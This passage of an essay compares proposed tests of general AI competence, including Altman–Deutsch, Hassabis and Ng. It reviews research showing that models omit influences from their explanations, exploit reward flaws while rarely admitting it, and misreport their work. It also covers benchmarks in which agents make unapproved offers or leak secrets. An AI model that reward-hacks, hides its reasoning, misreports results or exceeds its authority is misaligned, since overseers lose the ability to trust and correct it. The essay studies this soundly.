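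Deutsch's argument is a strong objection to any fixed list of right answers, but a much weaker one to tests in general. A university hiring a physicist has no list of correct outputs either, but it still learns something from interviewing the candidates. His argument does imply that Altman's test could wrongly fail a general system. The system might decline to work on quantum gravity because it found something else more interesting, and the test would count that as inability.

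### What AI had solved by November 2026

Altman's question requires the system to choose a problem, solve it, and give a true account of the work. Two results from 2026 show how separate these requirements can be. Both concern the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out.

Earlier in the year, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann said they do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's account. Then, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis itself.

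| | The 67.2% result | The Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | An Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician | Alpöge |
| Who chose the route | Mostly Claude | Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion |
| Who told the story | Claude, with transcripts | Alpöge |

The Riemann proof meets the demand for a solution. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It runs to 17 million lines. Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Within a day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof, and every program accepted it.

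Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean shows that the steps follow, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. A file could contain a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that reviewers used separately written tools to match the conclusion to a vetted statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared mathematics library.

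The check can't show how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge and how much to Claude. By Alpöge's account, he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude supplied a key suggestion late in the argument. A strong mathematician proved the theorem with help from a strong assistant. Altman's test is about a model that does the work itself, so the 67.2% result is closer to it, though a far smaller achievement.

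Williams also lists a September solution to Navier–Stokes, another famous problem, and 706 significant results that OpenAI released on one day in October. If a test required only the solution to an open mathematical problem, AI would have passed it many times by the end of 2026.

### Who chose the problem

We can't learn anything about Claude from the choice of the Riemann hypothesis. The problem was 167 years old, carried a million-dollar prize, and had attracted Alpöge since his student days. The story of why anybody worked on it would be about Riemann, generations of mathematicians and Alpöge.

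The 67.2% result is more interesting. Jarred Sumner, the employee who started the project, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Nobody had asked for a better bound on the share of zeros. Claude came across it while working on the hypothesis and recognized that it was worth pursuing.

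A researcher therefore chooses a field, then a problem, then a part of the problem that looks manageable, then a method. Claude seems to have made the later choices in this project but none of the earlier ones. Supervisors also give many doctoral students their topics, so it would be unfair to require a machine to choose everything. Deutsch would probably object that the first choice is the important one. His remark about motivations suggests that a system which never decides what it wants to understand is still converting a prompt into output, however long that takes.

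A judge can't solve this by saying "choose a problem", since that is a prompt too. But the judge can test whether the choice depends on reasons. For example, the judge can give the system a budget and a library but no assignment, and run it many times from the same starting point. If it picks the most famous open problem in nearly every run, fame probably explains the choice. The judge can also change a relevant fact, such as by adding a paper to the library that solves the chosen problem or shows that the necessary data don't exist. A system that chose the problem for good reasons should then drop it, while one that is repeating what mathematicians usually say about important problems may carry on and give the same justification.

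The choice of question is harder to score, because comparing it with the questions human researchers pursued penalizes good questions that nobody happened to ask. Waiting to see whether other researchers take up the problem is fairer, but a five-year delay makes the test of little use when results are needed soon.

### Two kinds of account

A judge who asks for the story of a proof might want to know why the theorem is true or how the prover found it. These are different questions, because a mathematician who reached a theorem through a lucky mistake can still explain clearly why it holds.

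The Riemann proof came without a readable answer to either. Alpöge tried to produce a version for people, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). He expects the argument can be made much simpler. His own account at least outlines the search, but it is a person's account of a joint project. For the 67.2% result, Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it arrived at the finding, with detailed transcripts. That is very nearly what Altman described, apart from the size of the discovery and the choice of the original goal.

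Claude's explanation is good evidence only if it accurately describes how Claude reached its answer. It could instead be a post-hoc account, which is composed afterward and need not match that process. A language model's training data includes thousands of scientists' memoirs, so it could write a realistic discovery story, with a hard problem, false starts and a sudden connection between two old papers, about work it never did.

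### Do models describe their own reasoning accurately?

Researchers have tested models' explanations by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and pushed them toward particular answers in two ways. In one, the question followed worked examples whose right answer was always (A). In the other, the user said they thought a certain answer was correct. Both shifted the models' answers, and the user's remark had the larger effect, cutting accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models also wrote step-by-step reasoning in support of their answers. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the influence.

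Those models are now very old. Newer ones write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. Anthropic researchers tested two of these newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

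The same researchers trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let them earn a reward without doing the task properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time. In most of the tasks, they mentioned this in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

A planted hint can show that a model's explanation left something out, but finding out what happened instead requires looking inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features approximated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schoolchildren add, and the model had evidently learned that explanation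 from people, though it had learned the method it used from somewhere else.

These results are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may be quite different for a current model. They still show that an explanation can be fluent, sensible and correct but misdescribe what the model did.

### People do it too

Humans also give false accounts of how they solve problems. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses the classic example, an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Maier wanted them to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually brushed a cord so that it swayed. Most of those who then solved the problem did so within 45 seconds.

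Maier asked them how they had thought of it. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described a vision of monkeys swinging through trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swaying cord. Maier gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before he gave them the useful one. They said the useless hint had helped them and denied that the useful one had.

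Nisbett and Wilson found the same thing in a simpler setting. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

People will even explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained the "choice" without difficulty. One praised the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

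The tasks have too little in common for the models' 25% and 39%, set beside Maier's third, to show that machines and people are equally candid. Judging by the human studies, though, many people would not qualify as generally intelligent if that required a true account of their own thinking. A false account is therefore only weak evidence against general competence. Nor is a plausible account strong evidence of competence unless someone has checked it.

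### Checking a story against the record

A machine's story of a discovery is much easier to check than a person's. A model can add two numbers without writing anything down, but to work on a problem for a day and a half, it needs files, scripts and messages to keep track of what it's doing. Claude and its assistants ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and downloaded 54 papers, so most claims about how that project went should be possible to check against the records.

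Claude produced too much material for a judge to read in full. Its 31 million tokens, or word fragments, are roughly 23 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 1,550 hours, or 39 working weeks. The judge has to sample, which works well if the story consists of specific claims. If a story makes 40 checkable claims and 8 are false, a judge who checks 10 at random has a 92% chance of catching at least one false claim.

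A useful claim is one that the record could contradict. "I was inspired by the beauty of the primes" isn't, but these are:

- *The idea came from combining two papers.* The judge can see whether the system opened both before the idea first appears in its notes. If it downloaded one of them a day later to check for earlier work, the story is wrong.
- *I abandoned an approach because a numerical check failed.* There should be a script, a bad result, and then a change of direction, in that order.
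- *Nobody helped me.* The judge can search for suggestions from people.

Failed attempts deserve particular attention because the record of real work is full of dead ends, which a story composed from the finished proof tends to leave out. Claude's 650 failures are therefore a valuable part of its story. A judge could ask which of them came closest and what Claude learned from it, then check the answers against the record.

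Omitting failures isn't proof of dishonesty, since scientists do it all the time. The biologist Peter Medawar asked in 1963 whether the scientific paper was a fraud, because its tidy order misrepresents the thinking that led to it. Even Einstein, whose general intelligence nobody doubts, gave a disputed account of his own greatest discovery. A surviving notebook shows that he wrote down equations very close to those of general relativity in 1912 or 1913, rejected them, and came back to them in 1915. He later credited his success to a search for mathematical simplicity. The historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue from the notebook and his papers that physical reasoning contributed more, while other historians side with Einstein.

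Logs are also limited, because they record only what a system wrote and did. The models that used a professor's hint without mentioning it would have left misleading logs as well as misleading answers. The answer to "Why did you choose this?" is especially hard to check, because a log can't record a motive as a time-stamped event.

The best remedy is to run the work again with one thing changed, which is impossible with a human scientist. Anthropic suggests that Sumner's encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubts about making progress. Researchers could test this by restarting the second session twenty times with encouraging messages and twenty times with a neutral "continue". If Claude found the result equally often, the account of the discovery should no longer credit the encouragement. They could test the importance of a supposedly decisive paper in the same way, by rerunning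 the work without it. Forty runs of a day and a half each would be expensive.

Another control tests whether the story contains any information about how the system found the proof. The judge gives the finished proof, without the logs, to a fresh copy of the model and asks it to write a first-person account of the discovery. A second judge then compares the two accounts with the logs and must pick the one written by the system that found the proof. If this judge is right only half the time, anyone who had read the proof could have written the original account.

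### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a discovery test whose answer is already known. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915. Judges could assess the result without waiting for new experiments, because physicists have been testing the theory for a century.

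Much of what the system needs was in print by then. Einstein had published special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light, which conflicted with Newton's theory that gravity acts instantly. He had also argued that someone in a closed, accelerating box couldn't distinguish the acceleration from gravity, and in 1911 he predicted that the sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had developed the mathematics of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was moving 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Nobody yet had the idea that matter curves space and time, or the equations for calculating by how much.

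Mercury provides a good way to grade the answer. In general relativity, the extra shift per orbit is

Δφ = 6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the long axis of the orbit and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this gives about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43. A system could fit that number with an arbitrary correction to Newton's law, so a judge should also ask for the bending of starlight, which has to come out at twice Einstein's 1911 figure without further adjustment.

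Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. A scan of an 1890 textbook may include a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a book. Developers can check for leaks by asking the system about the First World War. Developers also have much less text to work with when they can only use older writing. A team led from the University of Zurich trained a family of small models called Ranke-4B on dated historical writing, using 80 billion tokens for each model, whereas leading models learn from trillions. The earliest model's training text ends in 1913, which is slightly too late for this test because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity that year. The team also built the models to study the past, not to do physics. No system appears to have passed Hassabis's test by December 2026.

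If the examiner asks for a new theory of gravity, the test also doesn't measure whether the system can choose the problem itself. Einstein's choice of problem was as unusual as his answer, so that request would have been a huge hint in 1911. The leading physicists who met at the first Solvay conference that autumn discussed radiation and quanta, and Max Planck later advised Einstein not to work on gravity. A stricter examiner would give the system the library and ask what was worth working on.

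Once developers have a method for dating text, they can repeat the test with other discoveries. A system limited to texts available in 1850 could try to explain the variety of species, and one limited to texts available in 1860 could try to arrange the chemical elements. Testing several discoveries seems more valuable than testing physics alone. Natural selection needs hardly any mathematics, so a system that discovered both natural selection and general relativity would be hard to dismiss as a specialist.

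### One discovery and general competence

Windows Central argues, against Altman, that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of topics. The events of 2026 strengthen this objection. Williams raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Solving equations may have very little in common with such tasks.

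Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about AI, takes nearly the opposite view of the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Yudkowsky argues that the methods should extend to making AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". If so, the skill is broad and would cover software, chip design and much of engineering. But it might not extend to the tasks Deutsch cares about, because no program can check whether a research problem was worth choosing or a wedding went well.

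A proof by itself could even count against general competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of systems built only for proving theorems could prove some famous conjecture, but only 2% of general systems could, because most have other strengths. The likelihood ratio would be 0.5. An observer who gave a system a 20% chance of being general would lower that to about 11% after seeing the proof. Claude is clearly not a pure theorem prover, but we know this because the same family of models writes stories and answers questions about chemistry, not because of a proof.

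The judge can broaden the test somewhat by asking questions after the story. Turing's examiner questioned the poet about a single word and was soon discussing Christmas and Mr. Pickwick. Someone interviewing GPT-8 about quantum gravity could ask how it would explain the theory to a plumber, which rival physicist would be most annoyed by it and why, or what it would have worked on if the first six months had gone badly. A theorem prover with a story-writing module attached might manage the prepared story but have trouble with these questions. Still, two hours of talk about one discovery covers less ground than a conversation in which the judge can change the subject.

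The test is worse at recognizing general systems that haven't discovered anything. No human being has solved quantum gravity, so the human baseline is zero. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would fail even Hassabis's easier version. The philosophers and scientists who argued in *Nature* that AGI has arrived make a related point, quoted in Daily Nous, that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

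Deutsch has a reply of sorts. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him about people who can't do certain tasks, he said that if a large share of the population can't do something, the cause must be in their software and not their hardware. In other words, their brains could do it, but they lack the knowledge or habits of thought. This may be true, but it only supports his theory of people. It doesn't fix the test, because the test counts only discoveries that someone has actually made.

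A smaller version would be fairer, because most adults can tell a true story about a problem they noticed and solved themselves. For example, someone wonders why the kitchen smells on Mondays, suspects the drain, pours bleach down it without success, and then realizes that the neighbors put their bins under the window on Sunday nights. This story meets all of Deutsch's requirements, since nobody set the problem, a test refuted the first guess, and a better explanation replaced it.

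Organizers could give a system and a group of ordinary adults the same unfamiliar material for a week, such as a town's bus records, complaints and weather reports, with no question to answer. Each would then tell a judge what they had looked into, why, and what had gone wrong. The organizers would keep everyone's notes and searches, and could plant a few oddities in the data without mentioning them, to make sure there was something to find. To pass, the system would have to correctly explain something nobody had pointed out, and its story would have to match its notes about as well as the adults' stories matched theirs.

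## Judging the work instead of the resemblance: Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, proposed the Turing-AGI Test in a New Year's letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He based it on learning a job, which nearly every adult can do, whereas few people ever make a scientific discovery. The subject, either a machine or a skilled human professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and the video-call program Zoom. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days, without revealing anything about it in advance. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

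As in the Lovelace 2.0 test, the machine doesn't have to seem human. Ng compares it to a remote worker without a webcam, whose employer mostly cares about the work.

### A week at the call center

Ng's only example takes up one sentence. The subject trains as a call center operator and then takes calls, with feedback throughout. A judge could turn this into a week at a company that sells washing machines:

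- **Monday.** The trainer hands over the manual, plays three recorded calls and asks what each operator did wrong. Customers can get a refund within 30 days, and only a supervisor can make an exception.
- **Tuesday.** The trainer plays the customers. The subject reads the whole warranty to someone who only wanted a delivery date, and the trainer says to answer the question first.
- **Wednesday.** The calls are now real. A man whose machine flooded his kitchen on day 34 wants his money back. A good operator asks the supervisor before promising anything, and the supervisor says no.
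- **Thursday.** The company extends the limit to 45 days for that model, including past purchases. A good operator applies the new rule and also calls the man with the flooded kitchen.
- **Friday.** The feedback stops. The judge counts solved problems, broken rules and repeats of Tuesday's mistake.

An interview can't show whether a correction made on Tuesday still affects the subject's work on Friday. The subject can keep notes on its computer, as a human trainee would, so a system with poor long-term memory won't necessarily fail, but it has to recognize what is worth writing down.

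Call center work would be a poor choice for a real test now. The judge keeps the job secret so that developers can't prepare a narrow system for it, but Ng has published this example, and companies already sell AI that answers customers' calls.

### Why Ng wants a test of work

Ng's main complaint is about hype. To him, AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and he says companies that promise it within a few quarters are using a much lower bar. He has seen the hype mislead high-school students, who avoid fields they expect AI to take over, and chief executives, who invest as if AI will soon be more capable than is likely.

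The complaint still applies. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

Ng shares the common worry that developers tune their models to published tests, and adds that a fixed test set covers only a small part of intelligence. He wants to keep the freedom Turing gave the judge but drop the deception, because the Loebner Prize rewarded fake typing errors and few people need a machine that fools judges. Most developers are trying to build systems that do useful work.

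Ng adds that it would be a good thing if every AI system failed the test, because that would deflate the hype and make a damaging investment bubble less likely. He is honest about this, but the fact that he would welcome that result is a reason for someone else to choose the jobs used in the test.

A reader of Ng's newsletter, *The Batch*, doubts that any job can be new enough for the test. A judge has to build it from familiar software, instructions and procedures, so a model might pass by recombining patterns from its training data. It might, but human trainees also rely on what they already know. A system that could do any job a judge came up with by recombining old patterns would still have general competence.

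The bigger problem is that Ng defines AGI as the ability to do *any* intellectual task but tests only one job. Even if the judge is free to choose the job, passing the test once leaves all the others untested.

### Schrittwieser's Strong Turing Test

In 2024, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher who helped create the game-playing program MuZero, proposed a stricter test that keeps the conversational format. In his Strong Turing Test, the investigator picks the answer they prefer at each turn, and the machine passes only if it beats human experts, whereas in Ng's test it only has to match them.

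This is much like voting in Chatbot Arena, but with experts among the contestants to provide the human baseline that Arena lacks. It is also faster than Ng's test, since an investigator could cover thirty subjects in the time Ng's judge needs for one job.

But a judge who chooses the better answer at each turn misses consequences that appear later. The man with the flooded kitchen would probably prefer an operator who promised him a refund on Wednesday. Only someone who followed the case would learn that the operator had no right to promise it.

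"Beats" also has to be defined numerically. If investigators truly prefer the machine's answer 55% of the time, an experimenter needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Turns in the same conversation aren't independent, so the experimenter would need more of them.

### Nine jobs out of ten

As of December 2026, no one seems to have reported running Ng's test, and Ng mentions a competition only as a possibility. Organizers would first have to decide how many jobs to include, who chooses them, how to grade the work and how skilled the human should be.

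Suppose they choose ten jobs and a system passes nine. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer who suggested an employment test in 2005, would have reported the fraction of jobs, 90%. A pass-or-fail test needs a rule, and the rule determines the verdict. Imagine that a general system has a 95% chance of passing any job, a system built for routine office work has a 60% chance, and the results are independent:

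| Rule | General systems that pass | Office-work systems that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one job | 95% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Pass at least nine of ten | 91% | 4.6% | 20 |
| Pass all ten | 60% | 0.6% | 99 |

Passing all ten is the strongest evidence that a system is general, but a rule that requires it fails 40% of general systems. The system with nine passes gets opposite verdicts under the last two rules, though the evidence is the same. About 32% of general systems and 4% of office-work systems would pass exactly nine, a likelihood ratio of roughly 8. Under either rule, that result raises an observer's probability that the system is general from 20% to 66%.

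In practice the results wouldn't be independent, so it matters which job the system failed. If it passed nine jobs that consist of reading and writing documents but failed at editing animation, its competence may be limited to documents.

The phrase "as well as a skilled human" also poses a problem. A machine exactly as good as skilled professionals would outperform its human rival only about half the time. If passing each job required beating the human, the machine would have about a 1% chance of passing at least nine out of ten. The judge should therefore accept small shortfalls and decide beforehand how large they can be.

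### Who chooses the jobs

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported results on 220 of these tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the experts 47.6% of the time. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, according to Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025).

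GPT-5.2 succeeded 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes this benchmark as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. A judge who drew tasks from these projects would have thought GPT-5.2 nowhere near passing, even though it would have seemed close on tasks from GDPval.

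The freelance scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, though Import AI (2026) reported the score as 16.1% in July.

Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Running Ng's test over several days is useful for checking whether a system learns from feedback, but the extra time doesn't by itself make the work harder for a machine. A judge looking for gaps in a system's abilities would do better to pick an unusual job than a long one.

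Test designers disagree about which jobs to include. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against choosing work by its share of the economy. They prefer fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and they leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on their benchmark in early November 2026. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that take professionals several hours.

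Economic value is a sensible basis for an investor's benchmark, but a test of general competence depends on how varied the jobs are. Drawing jobs at random from a government list of occupations, excluding those that require manual work, would be fairer than either approach. It would also stop an organizer from choosing jobs to influence the result.

Even a varied set of tasks can leave out much of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Mercor's benchmark for agents. They concluded that high scores wouldn't show that AI can automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

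### How good is good enough

Changing the grading standard can reverse a verdict as easily as changing the jobs. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits and 9 meant superior. In late 2025, models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of a 9 never exceeded 50%, however long they had. A skilled professional's work presumably falls between 7 and 9, but Ng doesn't say where.

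Employers at least know what work they would accept from their own staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the rubric they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's items on average.

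Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because a manager would send the work back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who graded only the writing could easily have missed this mistake.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two models and four others also fell short of the employee standard. This is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If tasks are removed once models master them, AI will always appear to fall short on those that remain.

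Replacing human graders with AI ones is risky. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its verdicts agreed with those of human graders on older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file.

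### A workday among colleagues

The trial closest to Ng's design is *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent spends one simulated workday in a company, in one of 60 occupations. It starts with a folder of background material but no assignment, and work arrives by email, chat and calendar. Other language models play its colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. Each of the 100 tasks has a list of things the agent must or must not do, and the agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement on the list.

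The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, passed 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. In three runs, it passed 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% every time. In one task it played a television programming director whose schedule had changed. It rebuilt the schedule correctly, but in two runs out of three it made the same kind of error as the call center's unauthorized refund, offering an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

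Such errors add up over a week. If an agent had a 68.2% chance of getting through each day without an error, and the days were independent, it would have about a 15% chance of an error-free five-day week. Few human trainees have an error-free week either, so Ng's judge would need to know how many mistakes a skilled person makes.

Barres and colleagues tried to find out by having 54 professionals do the workdays. Those who worked without an AI assistant met 39.6% of the requirements and fully passed only 6.2% of their days. By that baseline, GPT-6.2 Astra passes Ng's test easily. But the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, so Barres and colleagues treat the scores as a minimum. An employee with five years at the same company would surely do far better. Ng's "skilled human" could be either that experienced employee or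 a capable newcomer who trains alongside the machine, and a machine might well beat the newcomer but lose to the experienced employee.

The average agent led the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical requirements, but the comparison was much closer on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's secret. On discretion, the agent led by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. Agents often gave a secret away while declining to share it, because their careful wording hinted at it.

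How well models kept confidences was also only weakly correlated with Epoch's index of general capability (0.30, compared with 0.87 for everything else). This result is based on 36 requirements, so it could change with more data. If it holds, scores on other benchmarks poorly predict how well a model will keep confidences on the job, and a judge would have to include work that involves secrets to test this.

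Judges also need to write down their requirements first. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled their workdays well, without showing them the lists of requirements. Four of the five objected to only 22–38% of the failed days. When the advertiser got the unapproved offer, they approved the day's work every time, and some described the offer and called it correct.

### Learning on the job

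The agents in *CoworkerBench* work for only one day, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would do better on a second. According to *WorkWorlds* (2026), two earlier benchmarks that placed many tasks in one company also created or reset the environment for each task. A system would therefore start each task without the consequences of its earlier mistakes or anything it had learned from them.

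*The Agent's First Day* (2026) deals with trainees more directly. It has 50 workplace scenarios of two to six tasks each, with changing conditions that the agent has to explore. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 35% of the time, though it reached 63% of the intermediate checkpoints. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures are only a starting point.

Ng's test would serve his purposes better if it measured how much the training helped. The judge could give the Friday calls to a fresh copy of the system that had read the manual but missed the rest of the week. If both copies did equally well, the week of feedback didn't improve the system's work, either because it already knew the job or because it didn't learn. Repeating the test with a job much less familiar than answering phones would help show which explanation was right. People can't forget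 a week of training, so the organizers could compare new human trainees with ones who had finished the course, and see whether the machine gained as much.

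## How the eight tests compare as evidence of general competence

Of the eight proposals, only Turing's game has a clear pass on record. The last column of the table gives the narrow system that would probably have the best chance of passing each test.

| Test | Task | Judge | Scoring rule | Human baseline | Best result by December 2026 | Likeliest narrow system to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
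| Turing's imitation game | Pass as a person in a short chat | Usually a student or paid participant | Judges pick the machine about as often as the person | Built in (the confederate) | GPT-4.5 picked in 73% of games | A chat program with a well-chosen persona |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Pass as a person in two-hour interviews | Three people chosen by a committee | Two judges label it human, and its median rank matches or beats two confederates' | Built in (three confederates) | No trial reported | A model tuned to keep up one invented life |
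| Lovelace 2.0 | Write a story to a growing list of demands | The person who sets the demands, with a referee | Average rounds passed, with no pass mark | None | No scores published | A fiction specialist |
| Marcus's challenge | Answer questions about a new film or novel | Someone who knows the work | None fixed | 82% on a set of old films | 61.1% on the same films | A program that describes films and answers from its descriptions |
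| Alexa Prize and Chatbot Arena | Hold a conversation people like | Customers, finals judges or website visitors | 4 stars out of 5 and 20 coherent minutes; Arena only ranks | None | 3.81 stars (Emora, 2020) | A scripted socialbot |
| Mikhaylovskiy's six tests | Explain, pose a problem, design a deciding experiment, and three harder tasks | Not specified | None | None | No full trial reported | A program that fits equations and picks experiments |
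| Altman–Deutsch test | Solve quantum gravity and tell the story | Not specified | None | Zero, since nobody has solved it | No solution; Claude's result on the Riemann zeros is the closest | A theorem prover with a story-writing module |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Learn an unannounced job over several days | The person who designs the job | As good as a skilled human | A skilled professional | No trial reported; GPT-6.2 Astra passed 68.2% of simulated workdays | A system built for routine office work |

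The pass in Turing's game has some support from outside the United States. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in Finland, where the researchers had predicted that the language and culture would make imitation harder. At the end of the games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, their true accuracy when they decided could be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, so they may have had some ability to spot the machine.

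### What the tests share and where they differ

All eight tests rely on human judgment at some point, and most let the judge choose the subject and follow up on an answer, but how much freedom the judge has varies a lot. An interviewer in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet can raise any subject for two hours, while someone asking about a film has to stick to the film. Ng's judge can choose any job but must then stick with it for days. In the Altman–Deutsch test, Altman has already chosen the subject.

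A system passes Turing's game and the bet by seeming human. Jones and Bergen say the game measures substitutability, or whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. That matters for fraud and for some jobs, but standing in for a stranger during five minutes of small talk is undemanding. The other tests judge the quality of a system's performance, so it can pass them even when everyone knows it is a machine.

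Most of the tests also assess only the system's result. Altman's question is unusual because it is about how the system got its result, but the answer is valuable only if somebody checks it against a record of the work.

One way to compare the tests is by how hard it would be to build a narrow system that passes. A university team with handwritten templates came within 0.19 stars of the score required for the Alexa Prize. A system specialized in fiction or in describing films would be much harder to build, because it would need to know a great deal about how people behave. The long interview and the unannounced job are harder still, because the builder can't know what to prepare for. Passing either one would therefore be the best evidence of general competence, provided that the interviewer covered a wide range of subjects or the organizers used several jobs.

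A harder task isn't necessarily a better test of breadth. Most adults can manage a week at an unfamiliar job, but that week would reveal more about how a system copes with the unexpected than the quantum gravity task would.

### McPherson's case against single tasks

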